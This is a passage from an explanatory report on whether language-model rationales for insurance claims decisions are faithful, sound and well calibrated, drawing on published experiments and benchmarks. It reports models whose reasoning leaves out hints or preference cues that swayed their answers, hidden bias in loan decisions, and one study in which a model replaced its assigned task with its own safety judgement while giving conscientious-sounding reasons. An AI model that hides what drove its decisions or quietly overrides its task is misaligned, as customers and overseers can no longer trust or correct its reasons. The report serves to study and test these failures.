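If the decision stays the same, the rationale is not necessarily false. Consider an illness claim in which the event fell within the waiting period and an exclusion also applies with no exception. Either reason is enough to refuse the claim. The model gives only the waiting period, and the tester moves the event to a later date:

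| Waiting period applies | Exclusion applies | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Refuse |
| No | No | Pay |

Changing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, and only changing both shows that each one mattered. The incomplete rationale is still a problem for the customer. A customer who proves that the waiting period had ended would then receive a second refusal for a reason the insurer had never mentioned.

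Passing the tests is not conclusive either. A decision that stays the same when the postcode changes may still depend on the customer's age, the spelling in the claim form or the name of the hospital, and nobody can test every fact. Testing a single claim is also unlikely to reveal a small effect. For example, a lawyer's letter might change the result only when the decision is close.

The solution is to run many claims in pairs that differ in one fact. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) did this for loans, job applications and university admissions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model proposed facts that might affect the decision, and a program created two versions of each application that differed in one of those facts. The researchers then counted the pairs in which the decision changed.

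An invented claims example shows the calculation. An insurer runs 1,000 old claims with and without a lawyer's letter. Adding the letter turns 40 payments into refusals and 12 refusals into payments. If the letter had no systematic effect, the flips would divide about evenly, and a split as uneven as 40 to 12 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The letter's net effect on the payment rate is

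(12 − 40) ÷ 1,000 = −2.8 percentage points

The researchers then checked how often the model's reasoning cited the fact as a reason. They counted an influence as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of responses in flipped pairs.

Each edit must change only the fact being tested and leave the file consistent. If a tester replaces "accident" with "illness" in one line but leaves an X-ray of a fracture in the file, the file contradicts itself, and the model's response shows little about the waiting period. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their proposed facts because the edits also changed something else. *InsClaimBench* contains pairs of claims that differ in selected facts, though its purpose is to test whether the decisions are correct.

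Language models can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so one run of each version is not enough. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran each prompt 30 times. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model, and when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. A full investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2, which an insurer could afford for a sample of claims.

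Feature attribution has an equivalent test, which Jacovi and Goldberg call erasure. The tester removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score falls, then keeps only those inputs and measures how much of the score remains. In the earlier fraud example, the score was 0.60, mainly because of an early claim and missing invoices. The model gives 0.05 without those two inputs and 0.65 with only those two. The explanation passes both parts of the test because the two top-ranked inputs account for nearly all of the score.

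A model can also propose the change itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input to reverse their own decision, then ran the edited input to check whether the decision changed. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. An insurer could test any sentence that begins "we would have paid this claim if" in the same way, by rerunning the model on the edited claim before sending the sentence to a customer.

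Looking inside the model has not yet replaced such tests. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that describe a model's internal activity and asked it to predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate than those it made from the transcript alone.

### What experiments on language models have found

No published experiment has applied these faithfulness tests to insurance rationales on a large scale. The evidence comes mostly from tasks involving exam questions, opinions and predictions about people. Much of it concerns the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, which may differ from the rationale a handler sees.

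*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a hint, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the right answers, could sway a model that never mentioned it in its explanation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed the answer, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that included it, so detail is not a sign that a rationale is faithful.

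Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions. The share of reasoning traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, against 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword counts are crude, and in an earlier comparison of Young's, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 points apart. Still, the gap between traces and final answers is large, and a product that displays only the final answer would hide most of the acknowledgements from the handler.

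The hint tests are stronger evidence that models leave out reasons than that they make them up, because the rest of a trace can still be true when it omits the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends the view that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The illness claim with two sufficient reasons fits this view, because a rationale that gives only one of them is true but incomplete.

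Newer models still omit influences on their answers, especially influences they find in documents. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including several released in 2026. They asked the models for views on matters such as a local vote on resettling refugees, and supplied clues to the user's opinions. The clue was sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in a document, such as an email, that a software tool returned. Some clues stated the preference, and others left the model to infer it.

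The researchers counted the answers that followed the user's preference without any statement in the reasoning that the model was tailoring its answer:

unmentioned influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the tailoring)

If half the answers followed the preference and 40% of those stated it, the result would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. All 15 models stated the tailoring less often when the clue came from a document rather than a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did little to close the gap between messages and documents.

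A claims model gets most of its information from documents. If an old email in the file describes the customer as "always complaining", the rationale may not mention it, even if it affected the decision. The experiment tested users' opinions, not remarks like this, so the size of the effect in claims is unknown.

Han, Lee and Do (2026) test the reasoning itself in *RFEval*. They collected 7,186 problems, including law questions, and had a language model write a flawed argument for a wrong answer to each. They then placed that argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if the tested model had written it. On the medical claim, the inserted text might be "the waiting period has no exception for accidents".

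A model passes only if its original answer agrees with its original reasoning and the inserted argument changes the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer. Its new output must also be consistent, or openly identify the flaw before changing direction. Twelve models failed in 49.7% of cases, most often because they continued from the flawed argument and then contradicted it in their conclusion without explanation.

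That figure does not mean that half of all rationales are unfaithful, because under the third condition a model also fails if it spots the planted error, explains it and returns to its original answer, which is what a claims handler would want. The pass rate was 70% on law questions, 28% on mathematics and 24% on programming. Law is the closest of these to claims work, but the questions were multiple-choice and had no accompanying documents. After the researchers allowed for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was only 0.09, which they could not distinguish from zero.

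More favourable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. If an explanation is faithful, they reasoned, it should help somebody predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would leave. Other models predicted each answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

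gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 30% of the possible improvement (0.09 ÷ 0.30). The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations carried information about their behaviour. But most of that information was available to an outsider. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points.

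Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A handler who saw only the first case could not have detected this inconsistency, because the principle is respectable and fits the decision.

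Insurers can't rely on developers to have tested faithfulness thoroughly. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure them differently, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include them in its safety reports.

### How training produces convincing reasons

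A model can learn to write good explanations without learning to report what drove its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system trained on explanations written by people. This training favours plausible text but does not guarantee faithfulness. An insurer would create the same situation by fine-tuning a model on its handlers' old decision letters. The model would learn which clauses handlers cite and how they phrase a refusal, but the training would not check whether the cited clause had affected the model's own decision.

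Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour answers that earn a high score, can have a similar effect. The score often depends on the final answer and the format. Han and colleagues compared versions of two small models from before and after this stage. Faithfulness scores dropped from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. The researchers also applied a published scoring rule for reasoning steps to four DeepSeek models. Self-contradictory outputs scored slightly higher on average than consistent ones, at 0.67 against 0.63.

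Training a model to behave responsibly can also lead it to give reasons that hide a departure from its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined tasks in which models had to stay true to a source document. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning traces on one group of sources, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. The reasoning looked conscientious, but the model had replaced its task with a safety judgement, and a reader without the original instruction could not tell. A claims model might likewise depart from a harsh but valid policy term and give reasons that sound fair.

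Other results point the opposite way. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned planted cues significantly more often than ordinary models, which suggests that rewards based on fixed rules may encourage faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues studied successive versions of Olmo 3 and found signs that its explanations became more useful for prediction during the later stages of training. Han and colleagues, who instead measured consistency after a planted error, found a decline in the same family of models. Whether faithfulness rises or falls seems to depend on both the training and the test, so an insurer would have to test the version it uses and retest after an update.

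### Whether sound reasons are enough

A claims manager could reasonably ask why a rationale needs to be faithful if its reasons are supported and sound. Human handlers rationalise too. A handler may distrust a claim on instinct, search the policy for a reason to refuse it and find a valid one. The customer had no right to the money, the letter gives a correct ground for refusal, and an appeal would review that ground rather than the source of the handler's suspicion. On this view, holding a model to a stricter standard is unfair.

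The argument is strong for a single claim. A customer gains little from a faithful account of a bad reason, and a supported and sound refusal is correct however the model reached it. But the factor that drove the decision will also affect other claims, including those with no sound reason available. The model that paid an accident claim because it overlooked the waiting period will overpay illness claims, and an engineer who trusts its rationale will look for the fault in the wrong place.

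Hidden bias is harder to find, because each rationale may look acceptable on its own. Arcuschin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 assess pairs of loan applications that were identical except for one sentence about religion. In one pair, the model rejected the first application with the rationale that the applicant's debt was too high for their income. It approved the second, which had the same debt and income, with the rationale that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the concern. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision differed within a pair.

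How applicants wrote also affected decisions. Three of the seven models had approval rates 2 to 5 percentage points higher when the application suggested good English, and two had higher rates when the tone was formal. The applications were synthetic and the models date from 2025. The researchers also caution that their edits may have changed more than the intended fact, which could affect the apparent direction of a bias. But claims forms also vary in tone and fluency, and terms such as "reasonable and necessary" leave as much room for judgement as a loan applicant's creditworthiness. A model could approve one customer's physiotherapy as necessary, refuse another's as excessive, and give an acceptable reason each time. A bias of 3 percentage points would change the outcome of a net 1,500 claims in every 50,000.

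The comparison with human handlers also leaves out that a model is easier to test. An insurer can run a model on the same claim with two different postcodes in minutes, but it can't ask a handler to forget a claim and decide it again. It also has more reason to test the model, because any bias affects every claim the model processes rather than one handler's caseload. The testing can concentrate on decisions that involve judgement. Where the policy fixes the result, as with the benefit schedule in the medical claim, the insurer can recalculate the amount and has much less need to know how the model arrived at it.

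## How often correct claims decisions come with wrong or incomplete reasons

A model can decide a claim correctly but give wrong or incomplete reasons. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often this happens by scoring decisions and reasons separately. Both compare a model's answers with a reference answer, so they test whether the reasons are sound and complete, not whether they are faithful to how the model reached its decision.

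### Decisions and explanations in InsLogicBench

*InsLogicBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,621 test claims built from 110 Chinese insurance policies, mostly life, critical illness, medical and pension cover. Each claim is a short account in a customer's words. The tested model reads it with the full policy, quotes the relevant clauses, explains how they apply and decides whether the insurer should pay.

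The reference answers follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme for practical arguments, in which facts support a conclusion because of a general rule, unless a "rebuttal" defeats the argument. Liu and colleagues nest these arguments, so an exclusion rebuts the argument for paying and an exception rebuts the exclusion. A coverage clause applies only if all its conditions hold, but a single exclusion is enough to refuse the claim.

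The researchers chose which conditions, exclusions and exceptions would hold in each claim, and a language model wrote a story to match. A language model then judged from the story whether each condition held, and the researchers kept the claim only if these judgments matched their original choices. Three insurance experts reviewed 200 of the finished items and found that the policy supported the reference decision in 94.5% of them.

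In the results below, explanation coverage is the share of the reference answer's points that the model's explanation includes. Citation precision is the share of the model's cited clauses that match the reference, and citation recall is the share of the reference clauses that the model cites.

| Model | Correct decisions | Explanation coverage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
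| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 71% | 62% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 75% | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 84% | 40% | 84% |
| GLM-4.6 | 78% | 65% | 54% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 60% | 56% | 67% |
| Kimi-K2 | 77% | 62% | 60% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 64% | 59% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73% | 64% | 59% | 64% |

Refusal is the correct decision for 66% of the claims, so a program that refused every claim would not beat any of these models, but its accuracy would be within 7 points of the weakest model's.

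GPT-5.1 gave the most complete explanations, but six in ten of the clauses it cited matched nothing in the reference answer. Part of this mismatch comes from the scoring, because the reference answers leave out exclusions that do not apply, while the models often cite them. Some of these extra citations are useful, since a handler may want to know that the model checked an exclusion and ruled it out. But the handler still has to read them all to find the clause that decides the claim.

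The type of claim made a large difference:

| Facts of the claim | Correct decision | Number of claims | DeepSeek-R1: decisions / coverage | GPT-5.1: decisions / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions met, no exclusion applies | Pay | 881 | 88% / 81% | 93% / 92% |
| A condition is unmet, no exclusion applies | Refuse | 682 | 71% / 73% | 64% / 85% |
| All conditions met, an exclusion applies | Refuse | 556 | 82% / 66% | 71% / 81% |
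| A condition is unmet and an exclusion applies | Refuse | 502 | 85% / 57% | 78% / 71% |

All eight models did worst when the only problem was an unmet condition, getting 56% to 71% of decisions correct. Most facts in such a claim favour payment, and the model has to identify the one requirement they fail to meet. When an exception applied, decision accuracy fell by 12% to 19%, depending on the model, and explanation coverage fell by 5% to 9%. Longer chains of reasoning also led to omissions. DeepSeek-R1's explanations covered about 87% of the reference points when there were two to make, but only 54% when there were eight.

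### Why the second ground for refusal goes missing

A model has to establish every condition and rule out every exclusion to justify a payment, but it needs only one valid ground to justify a refusal. If it stops after finding one, it will make the right decision, but its rationale will leave out any other grounds.

The last row of the table fits this explanation. Two grounds for refusal give a model two chances to reach the right decision. Accuracy was higher in this group than when an unmet condition was the only problem, but explanation coverage was the lowest of the four groups. Length alone doesn't explain the gap, because explanations for claims with an active exclusion had to cover about five points on average, whether or not a condition was also unmet. All eight models still covered less of the reference answer when both grounds were present, by 1 to 10 percentage points. Liu and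 colleagues infer that the models probably find one sufficient ground and ignore the other, although scores alone can't show whether this happened.

Wrong decisions can't explain all the omissions either. DeepSeek-R1 decided 85% of the two-ground claims correctly and covered 57% of the points. Even if its wrong answers had covered none of the points, its correct refusals would have covered only about two-thirds of theirs (0.57 ÷ 0.85).

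In one of these claims, a woman had surgery for an ectopic pregnancy and returned as an outpatient with an infected wound ten days after leaving hospital. Her policy excluded pregnancy, including ectopic pregnancy, and covered outpatient treatment only within seven days of a hospital stay. DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused the claim under the exclusion but did not mention the seven-day limit.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested newer models on the same problem outside insurance, using rules for access to computer systems and for US food assistance, student aid and public housing. One family had assets above the public housing limit and owned a suitable home, either of which barred it from admission. The small open model Gemma-4-12B gave only the excess assets as the reason. If the family then reduced its assets, it would be refused again because of the home.

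The 20 models received the rules and the decision and only had to explain the decision, by default in two to four sentences. Arunkumar V then calculated whether changing the facts named in the explanation could reverse the refusal. On refusals with several reasons, the five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed this test 92% to 99% of the time. Some small open models passed less than half the time. Reasoning before answering helped, but on refusals with four or more independent reasons, pass rates fell below 80% in six of the nine sets of results from models that reasoned first.

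In the same study, asking for every rule that caused the refusal improved the explanations of every open model that had room to improve. The wording of the quality check also matters. Language models asked whether the stated reasons were correct approved nearly all the explanations, because those reasons were correct. A strong model could identify the faulty explanations when asked whether acting on them would work. An insurer could similarly ask a reviewer whether the claim would be paid if the customer fixed everything in the letter.

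### Rule-by-rule answers in InsClaimBench

*InsClaimBench* counts how many correct decisions came with a mistaken reason, which averages like those in *InsLogicBench* do not show. Its claims contain 86,656 judgements on atomic rules, about 23 per claim. Claims experts and language models drew up the rules from policies, laws and professional knowledge, and experts wrote the formulas that combine them into a decision and an amount.

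The researchers put the questions to six models in separate requests. For each rule, the model received the claim file and the rule's text and judged whether the rule was true. It then judged the three stages from the worked medical claim (contract and eligibility, event and causation, coverage and exclusions) and decided whether the insurer should pay. If it answered yes, the researchers asked for the amount in a further request.

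| Model | Decision correct | Decision and amount correct | Individual rules correct | All rules correct | Decision correct but at least one rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.19% | 64.26% | 89.31% | 14.68% | 67.49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.05% | 69.72% | 95.48% | 36.90% | 48.20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.29% | 73.15% | 94.58% | 31.96% | 51.03% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.46% | 69.21% | 87.13% | 26.51% | 54.63% |
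| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76.64% | 64.88% | 91.85% | 26.43% | 54.15% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.23% | 47.54% | 91.48% | 15.03% | 61.85% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of all claims, and they are higher as shares of correct decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol judged at least one rule wrongly in 60% of the claims it decided correctly (48.20 ÷ 80.05), and Kimi-K2.6 did so in 84%. An insurer that compared these two models by decision accuracy alone would see almost no difference between them. The reverse, a wrong decision with every rule judged correctly, occurred in only 2% to 5% of claims.

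These figures measure whether a model's separate answers about the same claim are consistent, because the models decided whether to pay without seeing the rule texts or their own earlier answers. The figures do not show that half or more of all written rationales contain an error. A rationale written in one go might mention only four of the 23 rules and get all four right. Some rule errors also do not affect the outcome, such as a mistake about one condition when another already defeats the claim.

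Four claims experts worked through about a tenth of the benchmark's claim families (groups of related claims). They made the right payment decision 96.79% of the time and got the amount right 96.32% of the time, well ahead of the models. But the experts had an advantage because they had the rule texts and calculation rules throughout. On individual rules, they scored 93.99%, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol.

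The experts reportedly judged every rule correctly in 92.46% of claims. Given their accuracy on individual rules, they would have to have got about four-fifths of the rules wrong in the few remaining claims. That seems unlikely for experienced professionals, so the payment figures are safer to compare.

All six models were least accurate at the event and causation stage, where they scored 70% to 76%. When GPT-5.6 Sol made a mistake at this stage, its payment decision was wrong 42% of the time, compared with 63% for mistakes about the contract and eligibility and 59% for mistakes about coverage and exclusions. Five of the six models showed the same pattern, so someone who checked only their decisions would miss many of their errors about the cause of a loss.

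One of the most persistent errors was misjudging whether an expense fell under a contractual exclusion, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 44% of the relevant property claims. Every model was least accurate on medical claims, deciding 65% to 74% of them correctly. Kimi-K2.6 decided 87% of motor claims correctly but only 70% of medical ones, so an overall score can mislead an insurer that sells only health cover.

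### When one fact changes

*InsClaimBench* also tests whether a model detects that a changed fact affects the claim. The researchers created variants of 375 base claims, each altering the evidence for one rule, which gave 3,405 pairs. The expert formulas determine which judgements and amounts should change within a pair and which should stay the same.

The models often failed to apply a change to the next step. When a model had judged a stage correctly in the base claim and the new fact should have reversed that judgement, it got the variant wrong 29% to 40% of the time. Amounts were more reliable, but even when a model judged all the changed rules correctly and had the right amount for the base claim, it gave the wrong amount for the variant in 9% to 19% of pairs.

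A model can get the payment right despite such a failure. If the hospital in the medical claim were outside the policy's cover, the insurer would owe nothing whether the claim was for an accident or an illness. The waiting period would also bar payment for the illness, but a model that overlooked it would still give the right amount for both claims.

The researchers looked for errors of this kind in pairs where the correct amount stayed the same and the model got it right both times, but at least one stage should have changed. The models misjudged such a stage in 27% to 68% of these pairs, and an audit that checked only payments would miss these errors. Only 111 to 147 pairs per model qualified, so the percentages are rough.

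### Newer models and real claims

Both benchmarks use synthetic files. The claims in *InsLogicBench* state all the necessary facts, whereas real files have missing pages, conflicting reports and vague descriptions. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the claims in *InsClaimBench* and was also one of the tested models, but this probably made little difference. When a DeepSeek model generated the claims instead, no tested model's accuracy changed by more than 1.1 percentage points on any type of insurance.

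The explanation scores in *InsLogicBench* come from three language models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, which graded all the answers by majority vote, including their own. These three also received the highest scores for explanation coverage, which makes the ranking on coverage less certain than it looks. They may simply be better models, though, and the panel's grades correlated well (0.86) with those of human experts on a sample of 200.

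These judges had a reference answer. An insurer using a model to check rationales on live claims would not, which would make the task much harder. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, asked nine models to grade solutions to maths problems that had the right answer but flawed reasoning. The best, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4% of them as flawed, and GPT-5 only 51.6%. The models often solved the problem themselves, found that the answer matched and then overlooked or excused the flaw. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution whose only support for its answer was an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and credited the student with reasoning that was not there.

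The 195 adults in the study did not do much better. They identified 74.5% of the flawed solutions and were close to chance at noticing a missing step. The study used maths problems, not claims, but a claims rationale that omits an exception is also missing a step, and a reviewer who already agrees with the decision has little reason to look for it.

The models in both insurance benchmarks are weaker than the best available in December 2026. Those in *InsLogicBench* date from 2024 and 2025, and three of the six in *InsClaimBench* are "Flash" versions, which developers offer as faster and cheaper options. Stronger models make fewer mistakes with exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on a synthetic construction policy with five layers of exceptions. The policy excludes property damaged in order to reach a defect, restores that cover for projects of at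 least £100 million, withdraws it again for design defects and restores it once more from £500 million. In April 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each decided all 74 claims correctly.

Errors reappeared in a set of 20 harder claims. Three of the four model set-ups approved a claim on a £200 million project that failed an earlier condition, so the restored cover did not apply. Opus 4.7 also misjudged a claim on a £499 million project, just below the upper threshold. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right when set to reason briefly before answering, but not with its default setting, which answered immediately. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company developing a competing rule engine. No insurance professional checked the claims, and the study scored decisions rather than reasons. Still, the results suggest that even strong models have trouble when several exceptions interact.

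Studies of real claims have so far focused on outcomes. In *AI-Based Claims Handling*, Winder, Hommel and Hildebrand (2025) tested language models on exam questions and simulated claims, and compared them with an expert claims administrator on real cases. They report close to perfect accuracy on simple claims and up to 94% on complex ones, considerably better than the exam or simulation results would suggest, but these figures cover only the assessments and not the reasons for them.

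*Predicting Workers’ Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models* (Manathunga and Doan, 2026) used real disputes over workplace injuries in North Carolina. Language models given the full findings of fact predicted the state commission's decisions at least as well as specialised text-analysis methods. But those findings come from the commission's own record of the case, which a handler does not have when first assessing a claim. Mo and colleagues also studied real claims, made under warranties, but their model gave no reasons to check. The evidence on how often the reasons are wrong therefore comes from invented claims.

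### What a claim handler should check first

A failure in *InsLogicBench* shows how a handler could catch an error quickly. Chemicals splashed into a man's eyes at work and severely burned both corneas. After 185 days of treatment, his corrected vision was 0.03 and his visual field had a radius of 10 degrees. His policy paid a benefit for total disability and defined blindness as vision below 0.02 or a visual field radius of less than 5 degrees. He met neither threshold, so the reference answer is a refusal. GLM-4.6 recommended payment because he depended on other people's care and could not work.

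Much of the file supports that recommendation. The man was within the policy's age limits, reported the accident within three days, had completed the required 180 days of treatment and had a certificate of permanent visual impairment. A rationale listing these facts would be supported and plausible, and rereading it would not reveal the problem. To find it, the handler would have to open the policy at the definition of blindness and compare 0.03 with 0.02 and 10 with 5, which takes a minute or two.

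The models in *InsLogicBench* made the most mistakes on unmet conditions, and the rationale for a mistaken payment is unlikely to mention the condition that the model missed. When a model recommends payment, the handler should therefore begin with the policy's list of conditions rather than the model's reasons. Conditions with a number, such as a date, an age, a percentage or a medical measurement, are the quickest to check, and software could check many of them before the claim reaches the handler.

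When a model recommends refusal, the handler should look for exceptions to the exclusion it cites, and then for any further ground that belongs in the letter to the customer. An exception also has to belong to the exclusion that applies to the claim. In another *InsLogicBench* claim, a man hit his head in a fall and had surgery in hospital to correct his vision. The policy excluded vision correction and, in the next item, plastic surgery, with an exception to the latter for accidents. DeepSeek-R1 recommended payment because an accident had led to the hospital stay, although the vision exclusion had no such exception.

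The cause of a loss needs checking whether the model recommends payment or refusal, and it can be hard to establish even with the policy wording at hand. In one *InsLogicBench* case, a woman who had tested positive for HIV claimed for early-stage cervical cancer. Her policy excluded such cancers when they were "due to" HIV infection. DeepSeek-R1 recommended payment, which the benchmark counts as an error on the grounds that the positive test triggers the exclusion. But nothing in the file establishes that the infection caused the cancer. The exclusion formula from *InsClaimBench* requires a connection between the excluded fact and the loss, so under that formula the reference answer itself would be open to challenge. A handler would need medical evidence of that connection before refusing the claim.

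## What a confidence score measures and how it routes claims

Looking up a definition or asking for medical evidence takes time, and an insurer can't do it for every claim. It can use confidence scores to choose which claims to check by setting a threshold, letting the system act on recommendations that score above it, and sending the rest to a handler. This works only if a high score means that the recommendation is probably right, and many scores measure something else.

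### Where the number comes from

A statistical model trained on past claims produces a probability directly. In the prototype by Campos and colleagues, a model trained on 79,263 synthetic hospital claims gave the claim in the sample report a 79.8% probability of denial. The researchers counted partly paid claims as denied, so this figure is the probability that the insurer will not pay the full bill. In the sample case, the insurer paid part of the bill. Of 100 test claims with a predicted probability of at least 50%, 81 ended in a denial or a part payment.

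A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers score low simply because they contain more tokens, so developers often take the geometric mean instead:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

Here T is the number of tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a product of 0.65 and a geometric mean of 0.87. The geometric mean measures how predictable the wording was, so it depends on which words are included. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested a small open model on general question answering. When they averaged over the answer alone, a random right answer outscored a random wrong one about 80% of the time. Averaging over the whole output, including a longer explanation, reduced this to 64%.

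An insurer should therefore use the probability of the decision rather than of the full rationale. Even that probability can mislead if the model writes its reasons first, because it is then P(d | file, r), the probability of the decision given both the file and the reasons. If the reasons misstate the waiting period, the model may still give "deny" a probability close to 1.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, even if its developer doesn't reveal token probabilities, but the model generates the number the same way it generates the rest of its text. The small model tested by Alves and Vermeersch used only eight different values across 10,705 answers, and a threshold can't separate claims that have the same score.

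Another method is to run the claim through the model several times and count how often the answers agree. If four of five runs recommend payment, the score is 0.8. The score falls when the answers vary, but it stays high when the model makes the same mistake every time. In the earlier test with the police officer's bitten ankle, six of seven models gave the wrong answer in all ten trials, so each of those six would have scored 1.0.

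Long answers can also agree with each other when they are wrong. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented a life story to match. Repeated biographies were very similar, but the answers varied when the researchers asked only about the profession. An insurer could likewise ask a short question several times, such as whether the accident caused the injury, and compare those answers instead of complete rationales.

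A second model's agreement is weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be, even when the two models come from different companies. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, put 41 questions about a synthetic folder of finance and insurance documents to models from six companies. The models tended to fail on the same questions, and the average correlation between pairs of models was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under a provisional regrading.

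### An average of quality ratings

The "overall confidence" of 0.87 in the report by Campos and colleagues has a different origin. A coordinating language model collects results from four specialist agents, searches the policy documents and writes the report. Its instructions tell it to rate its own work from 0 to 1 on context quality (whether the information was reliable, clear and consistent), relevance, and completeness. The overall figure equals the plain average of the three ratings:

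(0.88 + 0.92 + 0.81) ÷ 3 = 0.87

This calculation doesn't use the outcomes of any claims. The researchers don't say whether reports rated 0.87 were right more often than reports rated 0.70, so it isn't known how the score relates to how often reports are right. The ratings also don't measure whether the conclusion is right, since a model can have reliable, relevant and complete information and still misapply an exclusion.

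Averaging also lets high ratings offset a critical gap. Suppose a search misses the clause containing the accident exception, and the model rates its report 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4. The average is 0.80, although the missing clause decides the claim. Similarly, in the sample report, the model gave completeness its lowest rating because it had not found this insurer's rule on pre-authorisation, the approval that some treatments need in advance. The report cited the lack of pre-authorisation as a reason to expect a denial, but the missing rule reduced the overall score by at most 0.06.

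The report also contained a contradiction that the ratings did not reflect. It recommended seeking pre-authorisation, although its table showed that obtaining it would raise the predicted probability of denial from 79.8% to 94.3%.

The researchers also ran more informative checks with a program. In 100 reports, an average of 98% of the numbers matched the evidence the model had received, and 214 of 216 citations pointed to passages it had retrieved. These checks test whether a report is supported, so they don't give the probability that it is right. An insurer could show the self-ratings as "report quality" and reserve "confidence" for a number it has tested against outcomes.

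### Calibration and its measures

A score is calibrated if recommendations scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time, and the same holds at other levels. To check this, an insurer needs the score for each past recommendation and a judgement of whether the recommendation was right. Here is an invented example with 100 claims:

| Score shown | Claims | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
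| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 90% | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.10 |

The system is overconfident at every level. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group:

ECE = (0.60 × 0.05) + (0.30 × 0.10) + (0.10 × 0.10) = 0.07

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score p and the result y, where y is 1 for a right recommendation and 0 for a wrong one:

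Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − y)²

A correct recommendation scored 0.95 adds only 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025, so confident mistakes increase it the most. The Brier score for the 100 claims is 0.148. A perfect score is zero, and a system that always showed 0.5 would get 0.25.

A score can have a low ECE and still be useless for choosing which claims to review. If the insurer replaced every score in the table with 0.80, the overall accuracy, the ECE would fall to zero, but every claim would have the same score. The Brier score would rise slightly, to 0.16. The loss is clearest in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. AUROC would fall from 0.71 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

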